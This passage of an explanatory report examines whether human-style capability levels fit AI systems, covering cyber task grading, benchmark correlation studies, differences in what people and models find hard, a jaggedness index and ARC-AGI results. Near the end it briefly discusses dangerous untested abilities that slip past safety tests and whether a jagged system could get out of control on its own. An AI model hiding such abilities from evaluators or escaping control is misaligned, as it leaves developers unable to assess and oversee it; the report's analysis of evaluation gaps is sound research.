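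In late 2023, models completed apprentice-level tasks 9% of the time, and by the time of the report they completed them 50% of the time. In 2025, AISI also tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks. (The government's announcement mentions a single task.)

AISI grades the tasks and reports how often models succeed at each grade, which is more cautious than assigning a level to the model. A 50% success rate on apprentice-level tasks is evidence of how the model would do on similar tasks, not of whether it has an apprentice's other skills. But the label can lead readers to assume it has those skills, as can the job titles in some developers' safety thresholds.

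For people, the claim would often be reasonable. Someone who has spent ten years learning a difficult task has usually learned much else along the way, including when to leave a working server alone, but a model has not had those years of experience. Some tasks may need long experience because the relevant facts are obscure and scattered, and a model might have learned those facts from its training data. Others may need judgement that practitioners rarely write down. Both kinds of task could carry the same label while being very different for a model.

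More recently, AISI has reported progress in a different unit, the time a task would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* covers what AISI calls a narrow set of cyber tasks. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends, though AISI says it is unclear whether this is a new, faster trend.

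The hours a task takes an expert are easier to check than years of experience, and they do not suggest a whole career. But they still rank tasks by how hard they are for humans. A task can take an expert all afternoon because it is intricate or because it is tedious, and tedium is much less of an obstacle to a computer.

### Reading a level off a curve

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* (2025) sets out a way to get a single level from results on tasks of varying difficulty:

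1. Group the tasks by difficulty, with several different tasks in each group, and run each task more than once.
2. Calculate the percentage of successful attempts at each difficulty.
3. Plot these success rates against difficulty.
4. Choose a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and find the difficulty at which the curve crosses it. That is the system's capability level.

Irregular acknowledges that this loses information, but argues that decision-makers often need one number. It uses the levels to assess risk. Several combinations of skills may make an attack possible, each with its own minimum levels, and a system poses the risk if it meets all the minimums for any one combination. For example, a model that can only write targeted phishing emails could not attack a large corporate network by itself, but the risk would be much higher if it also had basic skills in exploiting weaknesses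 and moving between machines.

The method needs the curve to cross the chosen rate only once. Irregular expects this because success rates are typically close to 100% on easy tasks, fall in the middle and end near zero. A system that fails some middling tasks and passes harder ones would have a different curve. Here are two invented systems:

| Difficulty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
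| Steady | 98% | 90% | 70% | 40% | 18% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| Jagged | 96% | 84% | 46% | 6% | 4% | 24% | 12% | 2% |

With straight lines between the points, Steady's success rate crosses 10% once, at a difficulty of 5.7. Jagged's falls below 10% at 3.9, rises above it at 5.3 and falls below it again at 7.2. Rating Jagged by its first crossing would put it at 3.9 and miss its 24% success rate at difficulty 6. Using the last crossing would put it at 7.2, well above Steady, even though it nearly always fails at difficulties 4 and 5. The last crossing is the safer choice for someone worried about what the system could attack, and the first is safer for someone who plans to rely on it. Irregular gives no rule for choosing between them.

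Changing the threshold can remove the extra crossings, so that each system has exactly one level, but which system is more capable then depends on the threshold. At 30%, Steady has a level of 4.5 and Jagged 3.4. At 3%, Steady has a level of 6.8 and Jagged 7.9.

Even a single crossing can mean different things. A 10% success rate could come from a system that has a one-in-ten chance of solving each task, or from one that always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the others. Given ten independent attempts at each task, the first would solve about 65% of the tasks at least once, and the second would still solve 10%. This difference would matter greatly to an attacker who can keep trying. An analyst could detect it using the repeated runs that Irregular recommends, by looking at each task separately before averaging.

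A bump in the curve can also be due to which tasks happen to be in the suite. If the suite had only four tasks at difficulty 6, Jagged's 24% could come almost entirely from one that happened to be easy for it, much as a pupil might do well on the paper towels task and badly on the sow bugs task. Rerunning the same four tasks would not show whether the bump was due to the choice of tasks, but adding new tasks of the same difficulty would help.

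Irregular asks for a "well-defined difficulty level" for each task but does not specify for whom. If analysts rank tasks by how earlier AI systems did on them, the curve should usually fall for similar systems. If they rank tasks by how hard people find them, it will fall steadily only for systems that do worse on roughly the same tasks as people do.

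## Do the skills of AI systems go together as people's do?

The level inference relies on people's skills going together and on people finding the same tasks hard. Researchers have looked for both in AI systems, mainly in language models. Models that do well on one benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) usually do well on others, and on most benchmarks this pattern is stronger than in people. But the tasks that are hard for models only loosely match those that are hard for people, and sometimes the order of difficulty is reversed.

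### How scores can agree while difficulty differs

These two findings are compatible, as three invented models show:

| Model | Competition mathematics | Reading an analogue clock |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 10% |
| Medium | 60% | 20% |
| Large | 80% | 30% |

The two sets of scores correlate perfectly. If a fourth model followed the same pattern, its clock score could be predicted from its mathematics score. Yet all three models are better at competition mathematics than at reading a clock, while most adults are better at reading a clock. A correlation only measures whether the models that are above average on one test are also above average on the other. It does not depend on the averages themselves, so it cannot show which test is harder.

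High correlations between benchmarks therefore help predict how a model will rank among other models, but they are no reason to think that a model with expert-level skill in mathematics also has the everyday skills that nearly every mathematician has. The large model above, for example, reads clocks better than the other two but still misreads seven in ten.

### Models that are good at one benchmark are usually good at others

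In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks, using methods that psychologists had long used on people. The tasks ranged from summarising news articles to school mathematics, and the average correlation between two tasks was 0.56. They then used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying quantities that could account for a set of correlations, and found three: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). Together these accounted for 82% of the variation in scores.

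The three factors were only moderately correlated, at 0.22 to 0.51. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling, so a change in training may improve one skill and worsen another.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) compared a much larger sample of 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. All the correlations between test scores were positive, with an average of 0.73. They note that the typical figure for people is 0.45 to 0.50. A single general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in the models' scores, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

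More recent studies have also found a strong general factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks and found one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the largest factor accounted for almost 70% of the variation in another collection of results, though up to three factors were stronger than chance would produce.

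The highest figure, 90%, is from Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). He applied principal component analysis to the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. The figure is the share of the variation in scores captured by the first component, which is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much variation as possible.

The six benchmarks in Krakauer's paper form 15 pairs, and all 15 correlations were positive, but the correlation between HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge, was only 0.04. The paper mistakenly gives the number of correlations as 28, which is the number for a different set of eight benchmarks, whose correlations were also all positive and averaged 0.82.

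MMLU-Pro was not one of the five benchmarks behind the 90%, so the two figures do not conflict. But the 90% clearly depends on which benchmarks are included. The 0.04 also needs some caution, because MMLU-Pro did not exist when the early models came out. The models with both scores are mostly recent ones that are closer in ability, which lowers the correlation.

### What inflates the figures

A wide range of ability has the opposite effect. If a researcher tested six-year-olds and sixteen-year-olds together, vocabulary would correlate strongly with height, because older children are taller and know more words. Most samples of models are similarly mixed, combining small models with large ones and old with new. In Burnell and colleagues' data, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size (the number of parameters, which are the values that training adjusts).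 Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between size and their general factor.

Release date has a similar effect. In Krakauer's data, it accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation in scores on each benchmark. If it accounted for 60% on each of two benchmarks and nothing else connected them, their scores would still correlate at 0.6. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so the trend explains part of the general factor but not most of it. This correction does not remove the effect of size, since developers release small and large models in the same month.

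Large models are better at most things, so it is fair to say that none of this is inflation if the question is whether to use a large model or a small one. But someone rating the newest systems is usually comparing models of similar size and age, and needs to know how well skills go together within that group.

Krakauer analysed models from three release periods separately, using four benchmarks. The first component's share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for the next six months and 64% after that. He connects the fall with the arrival of specialised reasoning models. The fall may be real, but the three samples contained eight, seven and four models, and Krakauer says that four are too few to confirm a second factor.

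Small samples are a problem for most of these studies. With 19 models, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.78. The first component also tends to be too large in small samples, because it is the combination of scores that varies most, and some of that variation is chance. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that their three-factor model fitted the data rather poorly, as they expected with such a small sample.

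The number of independent models is smaller still. Of the 29 in that study, 21 came from three companies, and many were different sizes of the same model. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates, partly by comparing names and parameter counts, but models with different names can share most of their training.

The benchmarks were also similar to one another. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests came from MMLU, a single battery of multiple-choice questions, and the three scores for specialised knowledge correlated at 0.98 to 0.99. None of the 12 tested spatial ability, which intelligence tests for people usually include. Ilić and Gignac also dropped questions on which stronger models did not do better, much as the OECD drops some tasks that break the pattern for 15-year-olds. They accept that similar tests may have raised their figures, but point out that even the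 verbal parts of a standard intelligence test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people.

The first component's share also depends on the number of tests. If every pair in a set of K tests correlates at r, the share is (1 + (K − 1)r) / K. At a correlation of 0.5, that is 60% for five tests and 54% for twelve. Krakauer's 90% on five benchmarks corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.88. That 90% should not be compared directly with the 40 to 50% for people, because people usually take more tests.

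Finally, people's scores are noisier because people get tired, lose concentration and can answer far fewer questions. Ilić and Gignac put the typical reliability of their models' scores at 0.97 and that of human subtests at perhaps 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. When two tests are equally reliable, dividing their correlation by the reliability removes the effect of noise. This correction raises the average correlation to about 0.61 for people and 0.75 for models, so noise accounts for a little under half of the original difference between the two averages.

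Models' benchmark results seem to go together somewhat more closely than people's test results, even after these adjustments. But the benchmarks in these studies are mostly written questions about academic subjects or programming. Haznitrama and colleagues gave 10 models three tests from neuropsychology. The models' average on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, but for one of the tests, a set of visual pattern puzzles, the correlation was 0.09. Ten models is a very small sample, but the visual test was also the least like the usual benchmarks.

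### Tasks from the psychology laboratory

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) moved further from the usual benchmarks by rewriting 13 tasks from psychology experiments as text and giving them to 54 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and run). The tasks covered working memory, cognitive control, memory for past events, social reasoning and judging one's own confidence. The largest model had about 400 times as many parameters as the smallest.

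On this wider set of tasks, the first component accounted for 39% of the variation. It had a correlation of 0.80 with size, and its share fell to 27% after the researchers removed the effect of size. This general factor is no stronger than the one usually found in people.

Hou and colleagues also compared how scores on particular pairs of tasks correlate in models and in people. For example, psychologists use both digit span (repeating a list of digits) and n-back (saying whether the current letter matches the one two or three places earlier) to measure working memory. Scores on the two tasks correlated at 0.317 among 345 people, but at 0.076 among the models. The models' scores were very reliable, so noise does not explain the low correlation.

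Hou and colleagues also had data from two more groups of people, covering six other pairs of tasks. In five of these pairs, the correlation was instead higher in models than in people. Only one of these differences was statistically reliable. The correlation between digit span and the Stroop task was 0.44 in models and 0.06 in people. In the Stroop task, the test taker has to name a colour while ignoring a word that may name a different one.

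Some of the connections in models may be between different skills than in people, so it would be wrong to conclude that models' skills are simply less connected. Even that is uncertain, because the difference between people and models in how much more strongly tasks correlated within categories than across them was within the margin of error.

Hou and colleagues also tested whether the categories help to predict a model's scores. When they predicted a model's score on a task from its general score, adding its results on the other tasks in the same category reduced the error by about 3%, with a margin of error that included no improvement. When they tried every way of dividing the 13 tasks into groups of the same sizes, about 15% of the divisions did at least as well as the psychologists' categories. They warn that this does not show that models lack such abilities. But it gives little support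 for using a model's result on one "working memory" task to predict its results on the others.

### What is hard for people and what is hard for models

Digit span also shows how much the order of difficulty can change. These are the proportions of lists that people and models repeated correctly:

| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Nine digits, forwards | 0.327 | 0.750 |
| Three digits, backwards | 0.961 | 0.611 |

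Nearly everyone can easily reverse three digits, but most people cannot repeat nine. The models did better at repeating nine digits than at reversing three, probably because the digits stayed in the text and repeating them only required copying, whereas people had to remember them. The two groups were not really doing the same task, and Hou and colleagues say that the models' results do not measure memory capacity. No people took the text versions, so some of the difference is due to rewriting the tests as text. But the three digits were in the text too, and the models still failed to reverse them nearly four times in ten.

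Larger models had less of this problem. The gap between forward and backward accuracy averaged 0.42 across all 54 models, about 0.20 for the nine with at least 27 billion parameters, and 0.05 for people. Hou and colleagues did not test closed models, which include most frontier models, and only three of the 54 reasoned at length before answering. A current frontier model could presumably reverse three digits easily, so the reversed order is good evidence about the models in the sample but weak evidence about the best ones. Larger size did not remove every difference from people, though. On seven of the 13 tasks, more than 70% of the models were over one standard deviation from the human average on the researchers' chosen measure, and larger models were not consistently closer.

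Haznitrama and colleagues found another reversal, this time with stronger models. The pattern puzzles came in two versions, one with pictures and one with strings of symbols. People averaged 81% on the picture version in earlier research, and about 44% on the symbol version in a small trial with nine participants per answer format. The models generally did better on the symbol version.

The researchers also compared the overall pattern of each model's results with people's. Of the ten models, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the strongest, resembled people about as closely as people resembled each other. The other eight models' results had a near-zero or negative correlation with people's. This might mean that the best models are becoming more like people in what they find hard, but the comparison included only 11 people.

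Studies of individual questions have generally found weak agreement between difficulty for models and difficulty for people. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found little or no positive correlation, in most of its datasets, between difficulty estimated from models' answers and several human-based measures, including experts' ratings. Some of the disagreement may be due to poor human ratings, because experts can misjudge what people find hard. NAEP's experts, for example, misjudged what eighth-graders would find hard when they wrote its level descriptors.

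Agreement was better when models were compared with people's actual results. *HUME* (2025) tested people and language models on 19 combinations of task and language, and their scores correlated at 0.52. Correlations for individual models ranged from 0.30 to 0.57. More capable models were not clearly closer to people, since GPT-5 had a lower correlation than GPT-4.1 mini. The scores are averages over whole tasks, which smooths out the peculiarities of single questions. With only 19 data points, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

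*The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, compares people's and models' answers on individual puzzles. It groups the puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. Models generally did better on the puzzles that more people had solved. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized open model, solved 18% of the puzzles that all three judgments had missed and 47% of those that all three had got right. But OpenAI's frontier model GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three had missed. A manual review of these puzzles found no single cause. For a model this strong, knowing that people fail a puzzle is little help in predicting whether the model will.

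Models are also poor judges of what people find hard. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) compared models' estimates of difficulty with students' real results and found a correlation of 0.34 for GPT-5 and 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. The models agreed more with each other than with the students. These results concern judging difficulty, not solving the questions, but they suggest that models may be unreliable at sorting tasks into human levels.

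These results suggest that the order of difficulty is partly the same for models and people, particularly across broad types of task. This overlap is much less reliable for individual questions, or when the same task can be given as text or as pictures. If a model passes a task that is hard for people, that is therefore some evidence that it can do tasks people find easier, but much weaker evidence than it would be for a person.

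### People and models on the same axes

The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmark scores into one number for each model. This is a reasonable summary when only models are compared, because their scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated. Most people, however, solve nearly all the puzzles in the ARC-AGI benchmark but do little better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern, so no single ranking can represent both people and models.

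An extension of the index from the summer of 2026 therefore has four axes. It places nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, on the same axes as the models:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI | Above the average adult, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, questions on chemistry and biology | Above all nine groups |
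| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks such as software engineering | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Legacy question answering | Older benchmarks that most models now pass | Unclear, since frontier models have not taken them |

This is consistent with the finding of a strong general factor, because that factor describes how models differ from each other, while the four axes also have to describe how models differ from people. In the invented example at the start of this section, one number is enough to rank the three models, but describing an adult who can read a clock and cannot do competition mathematics would take a second number.

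The four axes are less certain than they look in the table. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and a typical test taker has about six. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced different axes. The builders had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis, and that new versions of a model tend to improve on old ones. The assumption about experts already implies that people's skills go together in some form, so the result cannot be evidence that they do. Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently and put the best models below the average adult in fluid intelligence.

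### A single number for unevenness

The jaggedness index that Morris and colleagues proposed measures how uneven a model is compared with people. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each task, subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation. The result, a z-score, says how far the model is above or below people in units of the human spread.
2. Clip the z-scores at a limit such as 3 and −3, so that one vastly superhuman result cannot dominate the index.
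3. Take the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores across tasks.

An index of 0 means that the model is equally far above or below people on every task. In the two-task example, the mathematics competition is AIME and the visual puzzles are the first version of ARC-AGI:

| Model | z-score, mathematics | z-score, visual puzzles | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
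| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the z-scores. Gemini's index fell from 1.50 to 0.91 because the newer model improved much more on the puzzles than on the mathematics, which made its profile on these two tasks smoother.

It helps to know what the index would be for a person, since people are uneven too. Suppose that the two skills correlate at 0.5 in people and that scores follow the usual bell curve. About 7% of people would then have an index of at least 0.91, and about 3 in 1,000 would reach 1.50. On this rough comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro's profile would be very rare in a person, while Gemini 3 Pro's would be merely unusual. (The comparison is rough partly because the mathematics average comes from experts and the puzzle average does not.)

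Morris and colleagues offer the example only to illustrate the method, and two tasks are far too few to show a trend. If Gemini 3 Pro had done a third task and scored two standard deviations below people, its index would have been 1.76, higher than its predecessor's index on two tasks. Whether a model's abilities appear more even than its predecessor's can therefore depend on the choice of tasks.

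The tests' score ceilings also make the index harder to interpret. AIME has 15 questions, so the highest possible z-score is 2.50, and a perfect score on the puzzles gives 1.57. A model with full marks on both would have an index of 0.47. As models approach full marks, the index falls to this value whatever their skills beyond the two tests. A falling index can therefore mean that a model has become more even, or only that the tests have become too easy to show where it is uneven.

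### Filled valleys and new ones

Developers have since removed the weakness in that example. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI in 2026, compared with 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and an average of 64% for people. It also scored 90.4% on the second version, ARC-AGI-2.

By then ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, had released a third version, ARC-AGI-3, made up of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation solved all 135 games, while every frontier model scored below 1%.

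The size of that gap was partly due to the scoring. The score for each level is the number of moves a good human player needed divided by the number the AI needed, with the result squared and capped at 1. The good player is the second best of ten people who were new to the game. An AI that solves a level in ten times as many moves as that player therefore gets 1%. A person who needed twice as many would get only 25%, so it is misleading to compare the models' scores with the 100% of games that people solved.

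The scores rose quickly all the same:

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

ARC Prize reported the September figure in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and obtained it with its standard harness, the software that shows the model the game and carries out the model's moves.

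A model's score depends heavily on the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8% in the official test. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI says the low score was a surprise because it credits the model with solving a long-standing problem in mathematics. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every move. When OpenAI reran the test with one setting that kept the reasoning and another that summarised older material instead of cutting it off, the score rose to 38.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first.

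The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* includes a reply from François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize. He considered such settings fair as long as they are available to everyone and nobody developed them for the benchmark. Much of what had looked like a weakness in reasoning apparently came from making the model start afresh after each move, and a person who had to play that way would probably do badly too.

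Later results are higher still. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*, an article on the news site Paktechstan, that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in December, though only with a special test setup. Faisal also reports that the winning score in that year's ARC-AGI-2 competition was 91.25%, up from 24.03% the year before.

These gains may not extend far beyond the benchmark. Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after ARC-AGI-3 became public, and The Decoder suggests that Anthropic could have trained it on similar puzzles, although there is no evidence that Anthropic used the actual tasks. The researcher Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games. It had clearly beaten Anthropic's Fable models on ARC-AGI-3, but it only tied with Fable 5 on Witness. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before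 making a move, but in one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same genre, but his test cannot show whether Anthropic trained it that way.

The ARC-AGI results show that a known weakness can disappear within months once developers work on it. They cannot show whether models' skills are becoming more even overall, because ARC Prize looks for tasks that people can do and current models cannot. Each new version of the benchmark is therefore likely to start with a large gap between people and models, even if the gaps elsewhere are shrinking. To measure the overall trend, researchers would need to choose a broad set of tasks without regard to what models fail at, and give the same tasks to people and to each new generation of models.

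## How exactly does an uneven profile break the inference?

The effect of unevenness on the level inference is easiest to see in an invented population. Suppose scores on each skill follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A test taker has a skill if their score on it is above 0, so half the population has any given skill. Every pair of skills has the same correlation, r. For now, suppose also that tests are perfect, so test takers pass exactly when they have the skill. No real level is this tidy, and the model's figures are illustrations, not estimates for an actual system.

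### From one pass to a whole level

In this population, the chance that someone who has one skill also has a second is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. Sheppard found in 1898 that two scores are both above zero with probability 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π), a formula that SAS's *Compute multivariate normal orthant probabilities* explains. Dividing this probability by 1/2, the chance of having the first skill, gives the result.

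The two working-memory tasks that Hou and colleagues compared correlated at 0.317 in people and 0.076 in AI systems. Under the statistical model, a person who passes one task has a 0.60 chance of passing the other, and an AI system has a 0.52 chance. For AI systems, a pass on one task would therefore be hardly better than a coin toss at predicting a pass on the other. With a correlation of 0.56, the average in the 2023 study of 29 language models, the chance is 0.69.

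A test suite normally covers more than one skill, and more passes help. Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex*, cite a formula for the chance of having all of n skills. It treats each score as part general ability and part luck of the draw for that skill. Among people with the same general ability, the skills are independent, so the chance of having all n is the chance of having one, multiplied by itself n times. The formula averages this over everyone:

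P(all n skills) = average of Φ(Z√(r/(1 − r)))ⁿ

Here Z is general ability, which follows the bell curve, and Φ(x) is the share of the curve below x. At r = 0.5 the square root is 1, and Φ(Z) is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average is 1/(n + 1). The chance that a test taker with n passes has the next skill is therefore (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 6/7 after five passes. At r = 0 the chance is 1/2 after any number of passes.

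| Correlation | Next skill, after one pass | Next skill, after five passes | All of five more skills, after five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 0.076 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.317 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

At a correlation of 0.076, five passes give about as much evidence as one pass at 0.317. An examiner would need 18 passes to be 95% sure of the next skill at a correlation of 0.5, about 36 at 0.317 and about 190 at 0.076.

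The last column is the closest match to a level descriptor, because a descriptor covers all of its components. With a fairly strong correlation of r = 0.5, an examiner who tests five of ten components can be fairly confident about any one of the others, but the whole description will be true of only slightly more than half the test takers who pass.

Two of the assumptions make the inference look better than it would be in practice. One is that half the population has each skill. If only a tenth had each, as might be true of an expert level, then with r = 0.5 a pass would raise the chance of having a second skill from a tenth to a little under a third.

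The other assumption is that tests are perfect. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) describes models from educational testing that allow for two kinds of error. Test takers who have the skill sometimes slip, and those who lack it sometimes guess correctly or find a shortcut. With a slip rate of 10% and a guess rate of 20%, the chance that a test taker who passes has the tested skill is 0.82, and the chance that they have the second skill at r = 0.5 falls from 0.67 to 0.61.

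Jo and Wilson object to treating an AI system's errors as random in this way. A model's answer can depend on the question's wording, the formatting or the rest of the conversation, and a benchmark usually words each question only one way. If that wording happens to suit the model, the model will pass the question a hundred times out of a hundred, but this won't show that it can do the task as a user would word it.

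### A perfect correlation is not enough

Now suppose that r = 1, so anyone who is above average on one skill is equally far above average on every other. If the bar for both skills is at zero, as it is for people, everyone who clears the bar for the first skill also has the second, and the level inference is certain.

The untested skill may be harder than the tested one for AI systems, even if the two are equally hard for people. If its threshold is one standard deviation higher for AI systems, half of them still pass the tested task, but only 16% have the untested skill. Because the correlation is still perfect, all of those 16% are among the half that passed. The chance that a system that passes has the untested skill is therefore 0.16/0.50, or 0.32, so the inference is wrong about two times in three.

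With r = 1, more passes on tasks with the lower bar would not help, because the tasks all depend on the same score. A system that passes one passes five, and its chance of having the untested skill remains 0.32. A higher correlation does not help much either, since going from r = 0.5 to r = 1 raises the chance after one pass only from about 0.25 to 0.32.

The invented models that read clocks badly despite doing well in competition mathematics are an example of this. An examiner can find out how hard a task is for AI systems by giving it to them, but not by looking at people's results.

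The bar can also be lower for AI. If the bar for the untested skill is one standard deviation lower, then at r = 1 a system that fails the tested task still has a 0.68 chance of having the untested skill. An examiner who reasoned from how people perform would take the failure as proof that the system lacked that skill.

### Gaps inside, gaps below and strengths above

A level can misdescribe a system in three ways. The system may lack an untested skill at the level it has reached, lack a skill from a lower level, or have a skill from a higher level that the test did not cover.

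A model can have gaps within a level simply because skills that usually go together in people don't go together in the model. In *PhysElite* (2026), a test of language models on physics problems, the eight best closed models' scores on optics and thermodynamics differed by more than 20 percentage points on average. If an examiner tested a model only on the stronger topic and wrote "can solve Olympiad physics problems", the descriptor would overstate the model's ability in the other.

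A gap below the level is more surprising, because human skills often build on one another. Jo and Wilson describe models in which some skills are prerequisites for others, as addition is for algebra. If the prerequisites hold, someone who succeeds at algebra can almost certainly add, so an examiner need not test addition. But an AI system may not have learned the two in that order, or may solve the algebra without using addition. *PhysElite* reports this pattern too. Most of the AI models it tested did worst on the medium-difficulty problems, and four frontier models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored over 10 percentage points higher on the hard problems than on the medium ones. Only three models did steadily worse as the problems became harder.

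Some apparent gaps may be easy problems that the model has the skill to solve but handles badly. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports that a language model's internal state contains information about how hard a problem is. When the researchers pushed that state towards "easy", the model wrote shorter answers and got more of them right, because it made up less. A user who can't adjust the model's internal state still gets the wrong answer to such problems.

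An examiner who stops too early can miss strengths above the assigned level. If a system fails the Level 3 tasks that the test covers, the examiner assigns Level 2 and may never set a Level 4 task. Stopping there usually saves time with a person, but if the order of difficulty is different for the system, it can leave a dangerous or useful ability unnoticed.

### Which mistake costs more

When a level certifies competence, the harmful mistake is to credit a system with a skill it lacks, because someone will rely on that skill. Gaps in lower-level skills may do the most harm. A hospital that buys a system rated as good as a specialist will presumably check some of its diagnoses, but may not think to check whether it copied the patient's weight correctly. Morris and colleagues warn that users may see a model do very well in one area, overestimate its abilities elsewhere and trust it too much.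 If the hospital overlooks a strength, it loses little except perhaps an opportunity.

The harm a gap does depends on the stakes and on how often users run into it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) formalizes this with an economic model in which tasks lie along a line. The AI system has the right answers at scattered points and interpolates between them, so its expected error is larger in the middle of a wide gap.

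Gans compares the system to a bridge with spans that alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans. Weighted by distance, the average is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. A user who can tolerate spans of up to 6 metres would therefore accept the bridge if they judged it by the simple average, even though the weighted average exceeds their limit.

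When the known points are scattered at random, the gap a user lands in is on average twice as long as the typical mean gap, so the user's expected error is twice the error for a gap of mean length. If the system learns twice as many points, both errors halve, but the user's is still twice as large. The user's benefit from relying on the system is 1 − error/q, where q is large when mistakes do little harm or are easy to check. A user who cannot see where the gaps are should therefore rely on the system only if their expected error is below q. A system could be good enough for drafting emails but not for setting drug doses, even though its level is the same in both.

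The factor of two arises when a benchmark gives every gap the same weight, whereas users' tasks fall in wide gaps more often. If examiners drew tasks in the same proportions as users meet them, the average would be right, but users still could not tell from it which tasks to avoid. Gans derives all this from assumptions, not from data on actual systems, so the analysis shows how an average can mislead but not how much it does.

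When a level warns of danger, an untested strength above the level is usually much worse than a gap inside it. The gap makes the warning too strong, which may lead a developer to restrict a model without good reason. With the untested strength, the developer may release a model that can do something the safety tests missed. Morris and colleagues note that developers use safety frameworks to look for spikes in critical abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks. They warn that anyone who tracks only a model's general floor could be surprised by a spike.

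Gaps in a system's abilities can also affect how dangerous it is. A serious attack usually requires several abilities, and Morris and colleagues suggest that a very jagged system may depend on people to fill its gaps, which arguably makes it less likely to get out of control on its own. But an attacker may be quite willing to fill them. Morris and colleagues also describe a system whose gap makes accidents more likely, because it is superhuman in a narrow area but lacks the common sense to use its abilities safely.

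### Covered tasks may flatter the system

The argument so far has treated the choice of covered tasks as neutral, but there is reason to expect AI systems to be better at the tasks that examiners choose. Tasks that are easy to score are convenient for both testing and training a model. If developers train on the same kinds of task that examiners set, this selection effect will make a system better at the covered tasks than at the rest of the level, even if nobody cheats.

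The training half of the effect comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and adjusts so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the method, explains that a program can score some tasks, such as by checking whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests. For others, such as judging whether a reply is helpful, developers need a second model trained to imitate human judgements. The guide recommends using a program wherever possible because it takes little compute, gives the same score every time and is harder to exploit. It says that most of its own tasks were chosen partly for this reason. Examiners have much the same reasons to prefer answers that a program can mark.

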